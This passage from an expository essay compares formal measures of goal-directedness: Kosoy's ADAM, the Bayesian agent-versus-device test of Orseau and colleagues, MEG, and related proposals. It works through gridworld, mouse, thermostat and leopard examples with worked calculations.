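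Scores have no upper limit. If no program achieves the best possible result for a utility function U, then the best program shorter than a million bits falls short by some nonzero amount, because there are only finitely many such programs. A large enough lookup table falls short by less. Any program that does as well as this table must therefore be at least a million bits long, so with the Solomonoff prior as the beliefs, the table scores at least a million minus K(U). The same argument works for any other number of bits.

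Kosoy revised the definition in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she calls it the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum runs over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U, given the beliefs ζ_M. "Sup" means the highest value, or the limit the values approach if none is highest. M is a universal machine (a general-purpose programming language), and ζ_M is the Solomonoff prior for that language. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both U and M. The divergence term is gone, and the beliefs now add as many bits as we need to specify M.

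A computable policy can't score more than about K(π), so we can read the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the language used to measure K changes the score by at most a constant. Fernandez offered the same kind of guarantee, but it is more useful here because scores can be far larger than the constant.

For systems that anyone could build, however, the old limit more or less returns. In a comment on the essay, a reader considers a program that explicitly searches for good actions and stops after n steps of computing. Its length is roughly

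K(U) + K(n) + c_planner

and n can be enormous even when K(n) is small. For example, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ takes only a few dozen bits to describe, but no physical computer could carry out that many steps. A planner with this budget would almost certainly do at least as well as any real system by whatever utility function we choose. So if K(n) is 50 bits, no real system is likely to score more than about 2,050. The constant from changing languages could easily be that large.

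Kosoy replied that she knew about the problem and regarded this version as only a toy model. A more realistic one would replace K with a measure that also counts computation. Her original proposal included such a measure, C, which imagines a program that first builds a circuit and then uses the circuit to choose each action. C is a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which represents the time needed for each action
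- the memory the circuit needs
- the logarithm of the time the program takes to build the circuit
- the memory it needs while doing so

We choose the weights, which set how much each resource counts. For a learning system, building the circuit corresponds to training, and running it corresponds to use.

Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. Its mechanistic description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning is simple to state. If we count only length, a short program that searches every possible game to the end would play at least as well, so the network's skill adds little to its score. If we also count time and memory, that program no longer qualifies as simple, and the network's score can rise.

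The limit is now the complexity of a planner that can match the system, including its computing time, so it is higher for harder tasks. Unlike the speed prior of Orseau and colleagues, C also counts the utility function's own computing time. A trivial function that contains the clock's program is therefore about as complex as the clock, and it scores zero without any need to count its length twice. The score measures how much more work it takes to achieve the goal than to check whether it has been achieved. We still have to choose the weights in C, and they affect which systems get high scores.

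If a system scores highly, Kosoy hopes that we can also say which goal it has. She expects a stable answer for a strongly goal-directed system, but not for a rock. She conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, then around any given history one function is a rescaled version of the other. A reader doubted this, and Kosoy agreed that it was false as stated. We can pick an action that the system never chooses and lower the utility of everything that follows it to zero. The system still has no reason to choose that action, so its policy is ideal for the new utility function too, even though the new function isn't a rescaled version of the old one.

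## Comparing agent and device models on recorded behaviour

Kosoy's measure applies to a system's whole policy, but an observer usually has only a record of what the system did. Orseau and colleagues use such a record to calculate the probability that an agent, rather than a device, produced it. They define an agent as a goal combined with a policy that pursues it almost optimally. A device is a mechanism, as before.

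The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose we consider two explanations equally probable before seeing the evidence, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.05 under the second. These two probabilities are called the explanations' likelihoods. After seeing the evidence, we should consider the first explanation four times as probable as the second.

To calculate the likelihood of "it's a device" or "it's an agent", we have to specify which device or what goal the agent has. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many devices and many agents.

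### From two classes to one probability

We begin by choosing a class of devices and giving each device d a weight w_d, so that the weights add up to 1. If x is the sequence of inputs in the record and y the sequence of outputs, the likelihood of the whole class is the weighted average

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

where d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to those outputs.

For the agents, we choose a class of utility functions and give each function u a weight w_u. We then work out which actions are best for u in the system's environment, and write down a policy π_u that usually takes one of them. The likelihood of this class is

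M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

Finally, we give each class a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule. The halves cancel, which leaves

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Averaging keeps a class from scoring well just because it is large. If a class contains a million equally weighted rules and only one fits the record, the class has a likelihood of at most one in a million, even if that rule fits perfectly.

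The same thing happens to trivial utility functions. Suppose a system makes ten moves, with four options each time, and the agent class contains one trivial utility function for each of the 4¹⁰ possible sequences. Whatever the system does, exactly one of them will fit, so the class has a likelihood of 1 in 1,048,576, the same as guessing every move at random.

We first stated the comparative criterion as a comparison between the best goal and the best mechanism. Comparing weighted averages over the two classes gives nearly the same result if the best explanation in each class has a reasonable weight. Since the device average M_d is at least w_d · d(y | x) for every device d in the class, its logarithm is at most log(1/w_d) below that of the best device d, however long the record is. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the influence of the prior fades quickly as evidence accumulates.

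Nobody can calculate averages over every computable device and utility function, so the experiments use much smaller classes.

### A figure among four balloons

The experiments use the grid with coloured balloons from the discussion of description length. At each step, the figure tries to move up, down, left or right, and walls block some of its moves. The experimenters choose its moves themselves, so no hidden fact about the figure can confirm or refute the result. We can only check whether the method agrees with our own impression of the behaviour.

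The devices are the tables with 24 entries, one for each context, meaning a combination of the figure's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Within a context, a device may give the four moves any probabilities, and the prior treats all sets of probabilities equally. The average over the whole class then has a simple form:

M_d = Π 3! · (T₁! · T₂! · T₃! · T₄!) / (T + 3)!

The product runs over the contexts, T is the number of times the figure was in a given context, and T₁ to T₄ count how often it made each of the four moves there. It is easier to calculate this one step at a time. If the figure has made a move k times in n visits to a context, the class gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit.

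An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and each balloon has a weight of ¼. Its best moves are those that lie on a shortest route. It makes one of them with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. The prior treats every value of ε from 0 to 1 equally, so the class ranges from perfect navigators to figures that nearly always go the wrong way. For one balloon, the average over ε is

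π_u = (Π 1/n) · 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺))

Here T is the number of moves in the record, T⁺ is how many of them were best moves, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. The product runs over all the moves. For each move, n is the number of best moves available if the move made was one of them, and the number of other moves available if it wasn't.

### The results for six records

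Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are lower for better explanations. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better explanation by e, or about 2.7, and a difference of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
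| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, 12 to 1 |

The odds follow from the differences between the likelihoods. For the figure that turns at walls, the paper's printed posterior corresponds to odds of only about 31 million to 1, which doesn't match the paper's likelihoods. Both values strongly favour the device model.

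The detour shows that the method can detect a goal even when the figure pursues it fairly inefficiently. The figure takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route takes 36. If it never bumps into a wall, 51 of its moves bring it closer and 15 take it further away. An agent model that errs on about a quarter of its moves fits this quite well, whereas the device tables fit a long route through a maze poorly. On the direct run to the magenta balloon, the gap between the models is much smaller, because the device rule "keep going while the way is clear" predicts most of the moves.

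The figure that turns at walls is a less clear case than its odds of 110 billion to 1 suggest. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but that this seems less convincing given the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn". However, avoiding walls isn't one of the four goals in the agent class, so the odds count only against the idea that the figure wants a balloon. If the rule had been compared with wall avoidance, the goal people would actually suggest, the result might have been close to a tie.

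The two classes also use different information. We calculate an agent's best moves from the whole map, while a device responds to one cell and one earlier move. Adding the figure's position to the devices' input wouldn't have improved their predictions on the direct run, because a direct route never visits the same cell twice. A table indexed by position would give each move a probability of ¼, the same as a random guess, and would start to predict well only if the figure repeated the route. But if there were a scent that grew stronger towards the magenta balloon, the rule "move to the neighbouring cell that smells strongest" could predict the run as well as the goal does, and Bennett would say that the figure had no goal. The device class leaves this rule out because the experimenters gave the figure no sense of smell.

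In the fifth record, the figure heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. With a fixed goal, the agent class scores 92.1, and the odds favour the device by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), following a suggestion by Baker and colleagues (2009), psychologists who found that people often change goals in the middle of a route. This improves the agent's score to 30.3. If the figure never changes its goal, allowing for a change worsens the score by at most ln(t + 1), which is only about 4.6 after 100 steps. It also lets us track the probability of each goal over time. After the figure turns back, its new target remains uncertain until it has passed the entrance to the middle corridor, when the green balloon becomes clearly the most probable.

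The posterior compares the two classes on the assumption that one of them produced the record, so it can be high even when both explanations are bad. For the random record, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the figure is a device, but guessing every move at random would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either class. The devices are partly fitted to chance patterns. For example, after moving up and finding a wall in front of it, the figure happened to go right all four times.

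### Ten steps towards a balloon

A small example shows where an agent model's advantage over a device model comes from. Suppose the figure is moving right along a corridor, with the magenta balloon more than ten cells ahead. The figure has just stepped right when our record begins. It then takes ten more steps to the right, each the only best move for reaching the magenta balloon.

The cell in front is empty every time and the last move was always to the right, so all ten steps belong to one context. The device class gives the first step a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying these gives

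M_d = 3! · 10! / 13! = 6/1716 = 1/286

If the goal is the magenta balloon, all ten moves are best moves, and the average over ε is 1/11. That goal has a weight of ¼, so

M_g ≥ ¼ · 1/11 = 1/44

The inequality allows for the other three goals. Those balloons add almost nothing to the likelihood if they are behind the figure, and raise it to at most 1/11 if they are ahead in the same corridor. The odds therefore favour the agent by at least 286/44, or 6.5 to 1, so the probability of an agent is at least 0.87.

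Neither class began by expecting the figure to go right. The devices had to learn which of four moves it makes in this context, while the agents had to learn only whether it makes the best move or some other one. After T such steps, the agent's odds are at least

(T + 2)(T + 3) / 24

which is about 21 to 1 after twenty steps and 438 to 1 after a hundred. So the evidence for a goal appears to grow without limit as the figure keeps walking in a straight line.

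### Adding one rule

That conclusion is suspicious, because a toy car would also go straight down the corridor. Suppose we give a weight of w to the rule "repeat the last action", and leave the remaining 1 − w for the devices we already had. The new rule predicts all ten steps with certainty, so the likelihood of the device class becomes

M_d = w + (1 − w)/286

The table shows how the odds depend on w when the other three balloons are behind the figure. The last column is for a very long corridor.

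| Weight of the rule | Odds after 10 steps | Odds after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent, 6.5 to 1 | Agent, 42,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | Agent, 5.1 to 1 | Device, 4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | Agent, 1.7 to 1 | Device, 40 to 1 |
| 0.0193 | Tie | Device, 77 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Device, 4.5 to 1 | Device, 400 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Device, 22 to 1 | Device, 2,000 to 1 |

After ten steps, a weight of about one in fifty cancels the agent model's lead, and a larger weight puts the device model ahead. After a thousand steps, even a weight of one in a thousand is enough.

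The original device class already contained this rule, as the table in which every entry matches the last move. But the prior was spread evenly over a continuous range of probabilities, so each individual table had zero prior probability. We have only given this table a positive one.

The last column also depends on how we treat the agents. Their likelihood keeps falling because the prior on ε always leaves room for mistakes that the figure never makes. To be fair, we should let some agents be perfect too. If we put a weight of v on agents with ε = 0, the likelihood of the agent class stops falling at v/4, because the magenta balloon is one goal out of four, and the odds settle at

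M_g / M_d → v / (4w)

If v and w are equal, the device wins by 4 to 1, no matter how far the figure walks. The ratio is 4 to 1 only because we listed four balloons and one repetition rule. With eight balloons on the map, the device would win by 8 to 1 for the same behaviour.

### Which prior matters

Orseau and colleagues are right that evidence overwhelms the prior when two explanations keep making different predictions. In the corridor, the perfect agent and the repetition rule make the same prediction at every step, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. A bend in the corridor would distinguish them, because the repetition rule would send the figure into the wall.

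The prior of one half for each class is the most visible prior and the easiest to correct. Someone who believed that only one moving figure in a thousand was an agent would multiply the odds that a figure is an agent by 1/999. They would then be almost undecided after the direct run to the magenta balloon, but still confident about the figure that switched goals.

Assumptions within a class can affect the result far more than any reasonable disagreement about how common agents are. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, the odds went from a trillion to 1 for a device to 700 trillion to 1 for an agent. So someone who reports a posterior needs to say which devices and goals the classes included and how much weight the plausible ones had, as well as whether both classes started equal.

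The device class has to include simple rules like "repeat the last action", with enough weight to affect the comparison, and exclude devices that copy the agent's own planning. If the class were as large as possible, some device would eventually outscore any agent that makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a figure always takes the same wrong turns, and these make up 5% of its moves. The agent class treats them as random errors, which adds about 0.25 per move to its negative log likelihood. A device that contains a planner, the goal and a list of the wrong turns predicts every move. If this device takes 2,500 more bits to describe than the goal does, it starts with a penalty of about 1,733 in the same units and overtakes the agent after roughly 6,800 moves. Given a long enough record, the comparison would classify nearly every imperfect agent as a device.

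Simon McGregor, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, later became more doubtful about this kind of test. McGregor and colleagues observe that it requires well-defined classes of agents and non-agents to begin with, and they question whether it can tell the two apart even in principle. By their theorem, each deterministic table in the device class is uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment. The gridworld experiments avoid this result by fixing the environment and allowing only four goals. McGregor and colleagues also say that mechanistic and intentional descriptions of a system aren't competing hypotheses, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat them as alternatives when they apply Bayes' rule. We can still read the posterior as a comparison of two ways of predicting the figure's moves, without assuming that the figure must be either an agent or a device.

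### Training a classifier instead

If the classes are too large for us to calculate the averages, we can estimate the odds from examples. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and propose a ratio of the same form:

G(π) = P(π | drawn by choosing a reward function) / P(π | drawn at random)

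For the numerator, they choose a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. For the denominator, they pick a policy at random. They generate many policies of both kinds and train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability p that a given policy came from the first group. If the groups are the same size, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.9 scores 9.

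Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state, which policies with a goal tended to avoid. But a figure that runs in circles never stays in the same state either. Because random policies are the only alternative here, it could get a high score, although it looked like a device to Orseau and colleagues. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also measure a goal's predictions against random choice in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They consider the method of Orseau and colleagues the closest to their own.

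### Oesterheld's earlier proposal

Three years before *Agents and Devices*, Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already combined the intentional stance with Bayes' rule. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's. To state it exactly for a purely physical world, Oesterheld needed a way to find preferences in a world where nothing marks out the agents. The paper uses cellular automata, in which each cell of a grid has one of a few values and a fixed rule updates all the cells at every step. A structure is any pattern of values on a finite set of cells, and the probability that it has the utility function u is

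P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize u would have chosen this structure. If many other structures would serve u equally well, each gets only a small share of the probability. Entropy rises under almost any structure, which is why we don't conclude that things want to increase it. The prior P(u) favours utility functions with short descriptions, so it counts against any tailored to the structure.

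Unlike Orseau and colleagues, Oesterheld has no class of devices. Instead, a meaningless structure should get a high probability for a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value. Every structure maximizes such a function equally well, so somebody trying to maximize it might as well choose a structure at random. Explanations that involve a goal are therefore compared only with pure chance, which is a weak alternative.

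Suppose a block of 20 by 20 cells, each black or white, forms a perfect checkerboard. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If we can use 50 bits to describe a utility function that rewards checkerboards, it beats the constant function by a factor of about 2³⁵⁰, so we would say that the block wants to be a checkerboard. A simple mechanistic rule for how such patterns form would explain it better, but the formula has no term for such a rule.

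Oesterheld recognized that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the calculation. Nobody can compute the formula, even for a small automaton, so it is hard to find out how often that would happen. Oesterheld also left P(structure | u) partly undefined, because defining it exactly seems to require settling what a rational choice is.

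## Comparing a goal's predictions with chance

Oesterheld compared goals with pure chance, but in a formula that nobody can compute. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar comparison that we can compute, at least for small problems. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Unlike the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices, MEG doesn't give a probability that the system is an agent.

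### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In their main example, cheese is to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse sees which side it is on before moving. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. We can score the goal of getting the cheese in four steps.

1. **Draw a causal model.** It has three variables: the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. S affects D, and both affect T. We then treat D as a decision and add a hypothetical utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

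2. **Find the most random policy at each attainable level of utility.** The goal doesn't tell us how good the mouse is at pursuing it, so we consider every level of competence. We measure randomness by entropy, which is 0 for a certain choice and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the right and succeeding 60% of the time on the left. But that assumes a difference between the sides that the goal gives us no reason to expect. The most random policy succeeds 80% of the time on both.

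3. **Score the predictions.** For each of these policies, we average the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's actual moves. The 80% policy does best, with 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

4. **Subtract the score for random choice.** A coin gives each move a probability of ½, which scores ln ½ = −0.69. The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 all have the form

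π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over the available moves d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. At β = ln 2, the two moves have weights of 2 and ½, which gives the probability of 0.8. With several decisions, we add up the gains over chance:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n_D)) ]

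where n_D is the number of options at decision D. In a longer task, π_β also has to take account of later rewards.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

We can read these scores as evidence for the goal over chance. A score of 0.69 doubles the odds with every run. A score of 0.19 multiplies them by about 1.2 per run, so they reach roughly 47 to 1 after twenty runs.

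If we have only a record of the mouse's runs, we can average over those runs instead. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, but choosing the best β after seeing the runs makes it slightly too high in small samples. A mouse that chooses by coin toss and happens to reach the cheese seven times out of ten scores 0.08, although its true score is 0.

### Three properties

MEG doesn't change if we rescale the utility function. This is an advantage over fixing β at 1, as some methods for inferring goals from behaviour do. With β fixed, the predictions for a mouse that always gets the cheese score −0.13 if the utilities are ±1 and −0.018 if they are ±2, though both describe the same goal. MEG halves β when we double the utilities, so the predictions stay the same.

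We can also multiply the utilities by a negative number, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. They don't, both for simplicity and because consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident.

MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores zero, and one that follows the unique best or unique worst policy scores the maximum. That maximum depends on which options we count. If we also let the mouse move up or down, neither of which leads to cheese, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 4, or about 1.39, for the same behaviour.

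Finally, a system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. If the utility depends only on tomorrow's weather, all the mouse's policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is a coin toss, so the goal gives the same predictions as chance.

Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with performance. Suppose our 80% mouse always follows the smell of the cheese, which misleads it one time in five. The mouse is doing as well as it can, so it would get the highest score on their measure, but its MEG is only 0.19. We can answer this case by changing the causal model so that the mouse responds to the smell instead of the cheese's true position. Following the smell is then the single best policy, and the mouse scores 0.69. The objection is harder to answer if the mouse smells the cheese accurately but plans badly, because MEG has no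 separate measure of how well it could have planned.

### Searching for an unknown goal

If we don't know what a system might want, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. For example, we might suspect that the mouse cares about the cheese without knowing whether it wants to get it or avoid it. Apart from rescaling, there are only three possible utility functions: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. For the 80% mouse, the first two each score 0.19 and indifference scores 0.

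MacDermott and colleagues prove that we don't always have to look far ahead to find a system's goal. If the system can affect next week's outcomes only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff, and −1 elsewhere. To search for an unknown goal, the paper trains a small neural network to assign utilities to the grid's states.

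In one experiment, they replaced a fraction of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. At 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the best goal the network found. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that makes the best move more than nine times out of ten. This is probably because MEG's model makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless detour. The most predictive β always gives the same expected utility as the real policy, so a few falls make MEG predict poor choices everywhere. The network can avoid this by assigning utilities that penalise falls less.

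In another experiment, they kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by extending the goal region:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true goal | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gets a lower score because more policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts that route better. In the first row, the search did worse than the true goal, so it doesn't always find the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound.

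### How rich classes of goals bring triviality back

Every policy maximizes a constant utility function, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes for a reward of zero. But such a function scores zero under MEG because it predicts only random choice.

Trivial utility functions, which reward the system's own actions, are a bigger problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a version for policies that depend only on the current state. In each state, the reward is 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other. The policy is then the only optimal one, so it gets the maximum MEG.

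Policies that leave something to chance don't escape either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, which choose in the same way as the policies MEG uses. They show that any policy that gives every action some probability is ideal for some reward function. The simplest one is

U(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

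which rewards each action by the logarithm of how likely the system is to take it. Suppose a mouse goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is. With this utility function and β = 1, we predict its moves as well as anyone could, and it scores 0.19. If we allow all such functions, the highest score per decision is always

ln n_D − H(π)

where H(π) is the average entropy of the policy's choice at that decision. MEG then measures only how predictable the system is.

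MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that exclude the system's actions, such as its position in a grid. Under Cao and colleagues' condition for rewards that depend only on the state, a reward that reproduces a given policy on a grid with 40 squares and four moves must satisfy 120 equations with 40 unknowns, which is usually impossible. But if the states include a record of past actions, the original problem returns, which is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Leaving out too much is also risky, because the score will be misleadingly low if the system's goal depends on a variable we left out.

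### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard vary the mouse example in three ways to challenge behavioural definitions of goal-directedness. In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

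A system scores zero for goals it can't affect, which resolves the case of the missing cheese. The mouse's behaviour may be optimal, but MEG measures how much better than chance the goal predicts it, and a goal that ranks all policies equally predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That would be a problem if we divided each score by the maximum. Without that division, a score of zero just means we have no evidence of a goal. The mouse might still want cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

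Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole is harder, because the answer depends on what we mean by affecting the utility. The mouse affects which path it takes, so we would draw an arrow from its move to its path. But if both paths have the same utility, the score is still zero. It can rise above zero only if we decide that some difference between the paths matters, such as how long the fall takes.

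Rajcic and Søgaard say the same property may already deal with the stone. It does if we give the stone only one option, since chance then predicts its behaviour perfectly. But suppose we give it three options: left, right and stay. A stone pushed towards the cheese would touch it, so the stone's movement affects the outcome in the causal model. Staying and moving away avoid the cheese equally well. Staying therefore has a probability of ½ under the goal of avoiding cheese and ⅓ under chance, so the stone scores ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41. For the goal of remaining where it is, the stone scores the maximum, ln 3, as would Dennett's lectern.

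### A thermostat with full marks

The stone's perfect score depends on our assuming it has options that it doesn't. But a thermostat, which can do either of two things, also gets a perfect score.

Suppose the room is cold or warm with equal probability at each reading, and the thermostat turns the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. These responses make the room comfortable, and the opposite ones would make it too hot or too cold. Let the utility be +1 for a comfortable room and −1 otherwise. The causal model is the same as the mouse's, with the temperature in place of the cheese's position, the switch in place of the mouse's move, and comfort in place of getting the cheese. The thermostat follows the only optimal policy, so it scores 0.69 per reading. If the readings are independent, its total after a hundred readings is 69.

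The rule "on when cold, off when warm" makes the same predictions as the thermostat's supposed goal, which is why Bennett denied that thermostats have goals. MEG doesn't account for that rule, because it compares the goal's predictions only with those of a thermostat that flips its switch at random. Excluding the thermostat's own actions from the target doesn't help, because the supposed goal concerns the room. The problem doesn't come from a contrived utility function either.

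A high MEG is therefore good evidence that a system's behaviour is not random with respect to some outcome. To attribute a goal under the comparative criterion, we also have to show that the goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does.

### Replacing chance with a mechanism

We can make this comparison by changing only the last step. Let m(D) be the probability that a mechanistic explanation gives to the system's choice at D. Then

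score(U, m) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln m(D)) ]

This score equals MEG minus the mechanism's gain over chance, so existing MEG scores can be reused as one of the two terms. Rescaling the utilities still makes no difference, but the score can now be negative, which means that the mechanism predicts better than the goal. A goal that the system can't affect still predicts no better than chance, so any mechanism that beats chance predicts better.

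For the thermostat, the goal and the rule both predict every reading, so the score is zero. The original mouse also scores zero, because "move towards the smell" predicts its choices as well as the goal does. One decision with two possible observations is too simple a test to distinguish a goal from a reflex.

Suppose we put the mouse in a maze with twenty junctions, each with two ways to go, and it always takes the way that leads to the cheese. At five junctions, that way leads away from the smell. The best version of the smell rule then gives the mouse a 0.75 probability of following the smell at each junction.

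| Behaviour | Goal's gain over chance | Rule's gain over chance | Goal's gain over rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 20 readings | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Mouse with one choice, 20 runs | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Mouse in a maze, 20 junctions | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.2 |

MEG gives all three the same score, but only the mouse in the maze beats its rule.

Xu and Rivera allow for different baselines. They compare policies that pursue rewards with random policies, and they also compare policies for sparse rewards, which concern only a few states or transitions, with policies for ordinary rewards. We could also use a collection of simple reactive rules as the baseline. If we then averaged over the rules and over the goals, as Orseau and colleagues do, we would again be comparing agents with devices.

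As before, the result also depends on how powerful a mechanism we allow. Even in the maze, we could add the five exceptions to the smell rule so that it predicted every turn. The goal would then have no advantage over the rule unless we counted the length of the list of exceptions against the rule or moved the cheese.

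## Changing the situation to tell the explanations apart

In the maze, a smell rule with five added exceptions predicts the mouse's turns as well as the goal of getting the cheese does. If we move the cheese, the two explanations predict different turns, because the exceptions were written for its old position.

A record of undisturbed behaviour often contains no change like that. Animals tend to meet food and danger in a few familiar forms and respond with a few familiar movements, so an explanation based on the goal and one based on the familiar stimulus make the same predictions. As with the figure walking down the corridor, more observations of this kind don't change the odds between them. But if we find a situation where what the animal does has a probability of 0.9 under the goal explanation and 0.05 under the stimulus rule, that one observation multiplies the odds in favour of the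 goal by 18.

### The smell of a leopard

Bennett describes an animal that makes a certain movement whenever it detects a certain smell. The smell is usually evidence of a leopard, and the movement usually lets the animal escape. We could say that the animal does whatever will help it avoid leopards, or just that the smell produces the movement. On the evidence so far, the unity condition favours the second explanation.

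To find out whether that is right, Bennett says, we should sometimes give the animal other evidence of leopards, and sometimes put it where it needs a different escape. Suppose the usual movement is climbing the nearest tree:

| Situation | Prediction from the goal | Prediction from the smell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smell, with an empty tree nearby | Climbs | Climbs |
| Leopard in view, but the wind carries its smell away | Climbs | Does nothing special |
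| Smell, with the leopard visible in the only tree | Runs | Climbs |
| Smell on a cloth, with no leopard | Climbs | Climbs |

A cloth that smells of leopard can tell the two explanations apart only after the animal has had a chance to learn that the cloth is harmless. Until then, an animal that wanted to avoid leopards would take the smell as a sign of a leopard and avoid the cloth, just as an animal that merely reacts to the smell would.

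The animal also has to be able to find out what we have changed. Bennett points out that he could arrange for any animal to get food only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal won't do this unless it can learn that this gets it food, and its failure doesn't show that it isn't hungry. He therefore allows us to watch either its first response to a new situation or its response after several trials.

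### Anecdotes and regularities

Bennett was replying to a paper in which Dennett gave students of animal behaviour different advice. Dennett thought that instinct or conditioning could explain anything a species does repeatedly, but that novel acts "speak eloquently of intelligence". Because novel acts are rare, observers report them as anecdotes, which scientists learn to distrust. Dennett suggested collecting anecdotes about an animal until luck or undetected training becomes a more extravagant explanation than intelligence. He also suggested generating anecdotes under controlled conditions by setting traps that provoke new but interpretable behaviour.

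Bennett objects that we can't interpret a single episode, novel or not, unless we can bring it under some generalization about the animal. Novelty is a poor guide anyway, because a feat that owed nothing to the animal's past experience would have to be innate, like a reflex the first time it occurs, and so wouldn't be evidence of intellect. Experimental control doesn't solve the problem either. It gives us a better chance of finding what we are looking for, but in principle we could make the same observations without intervening.

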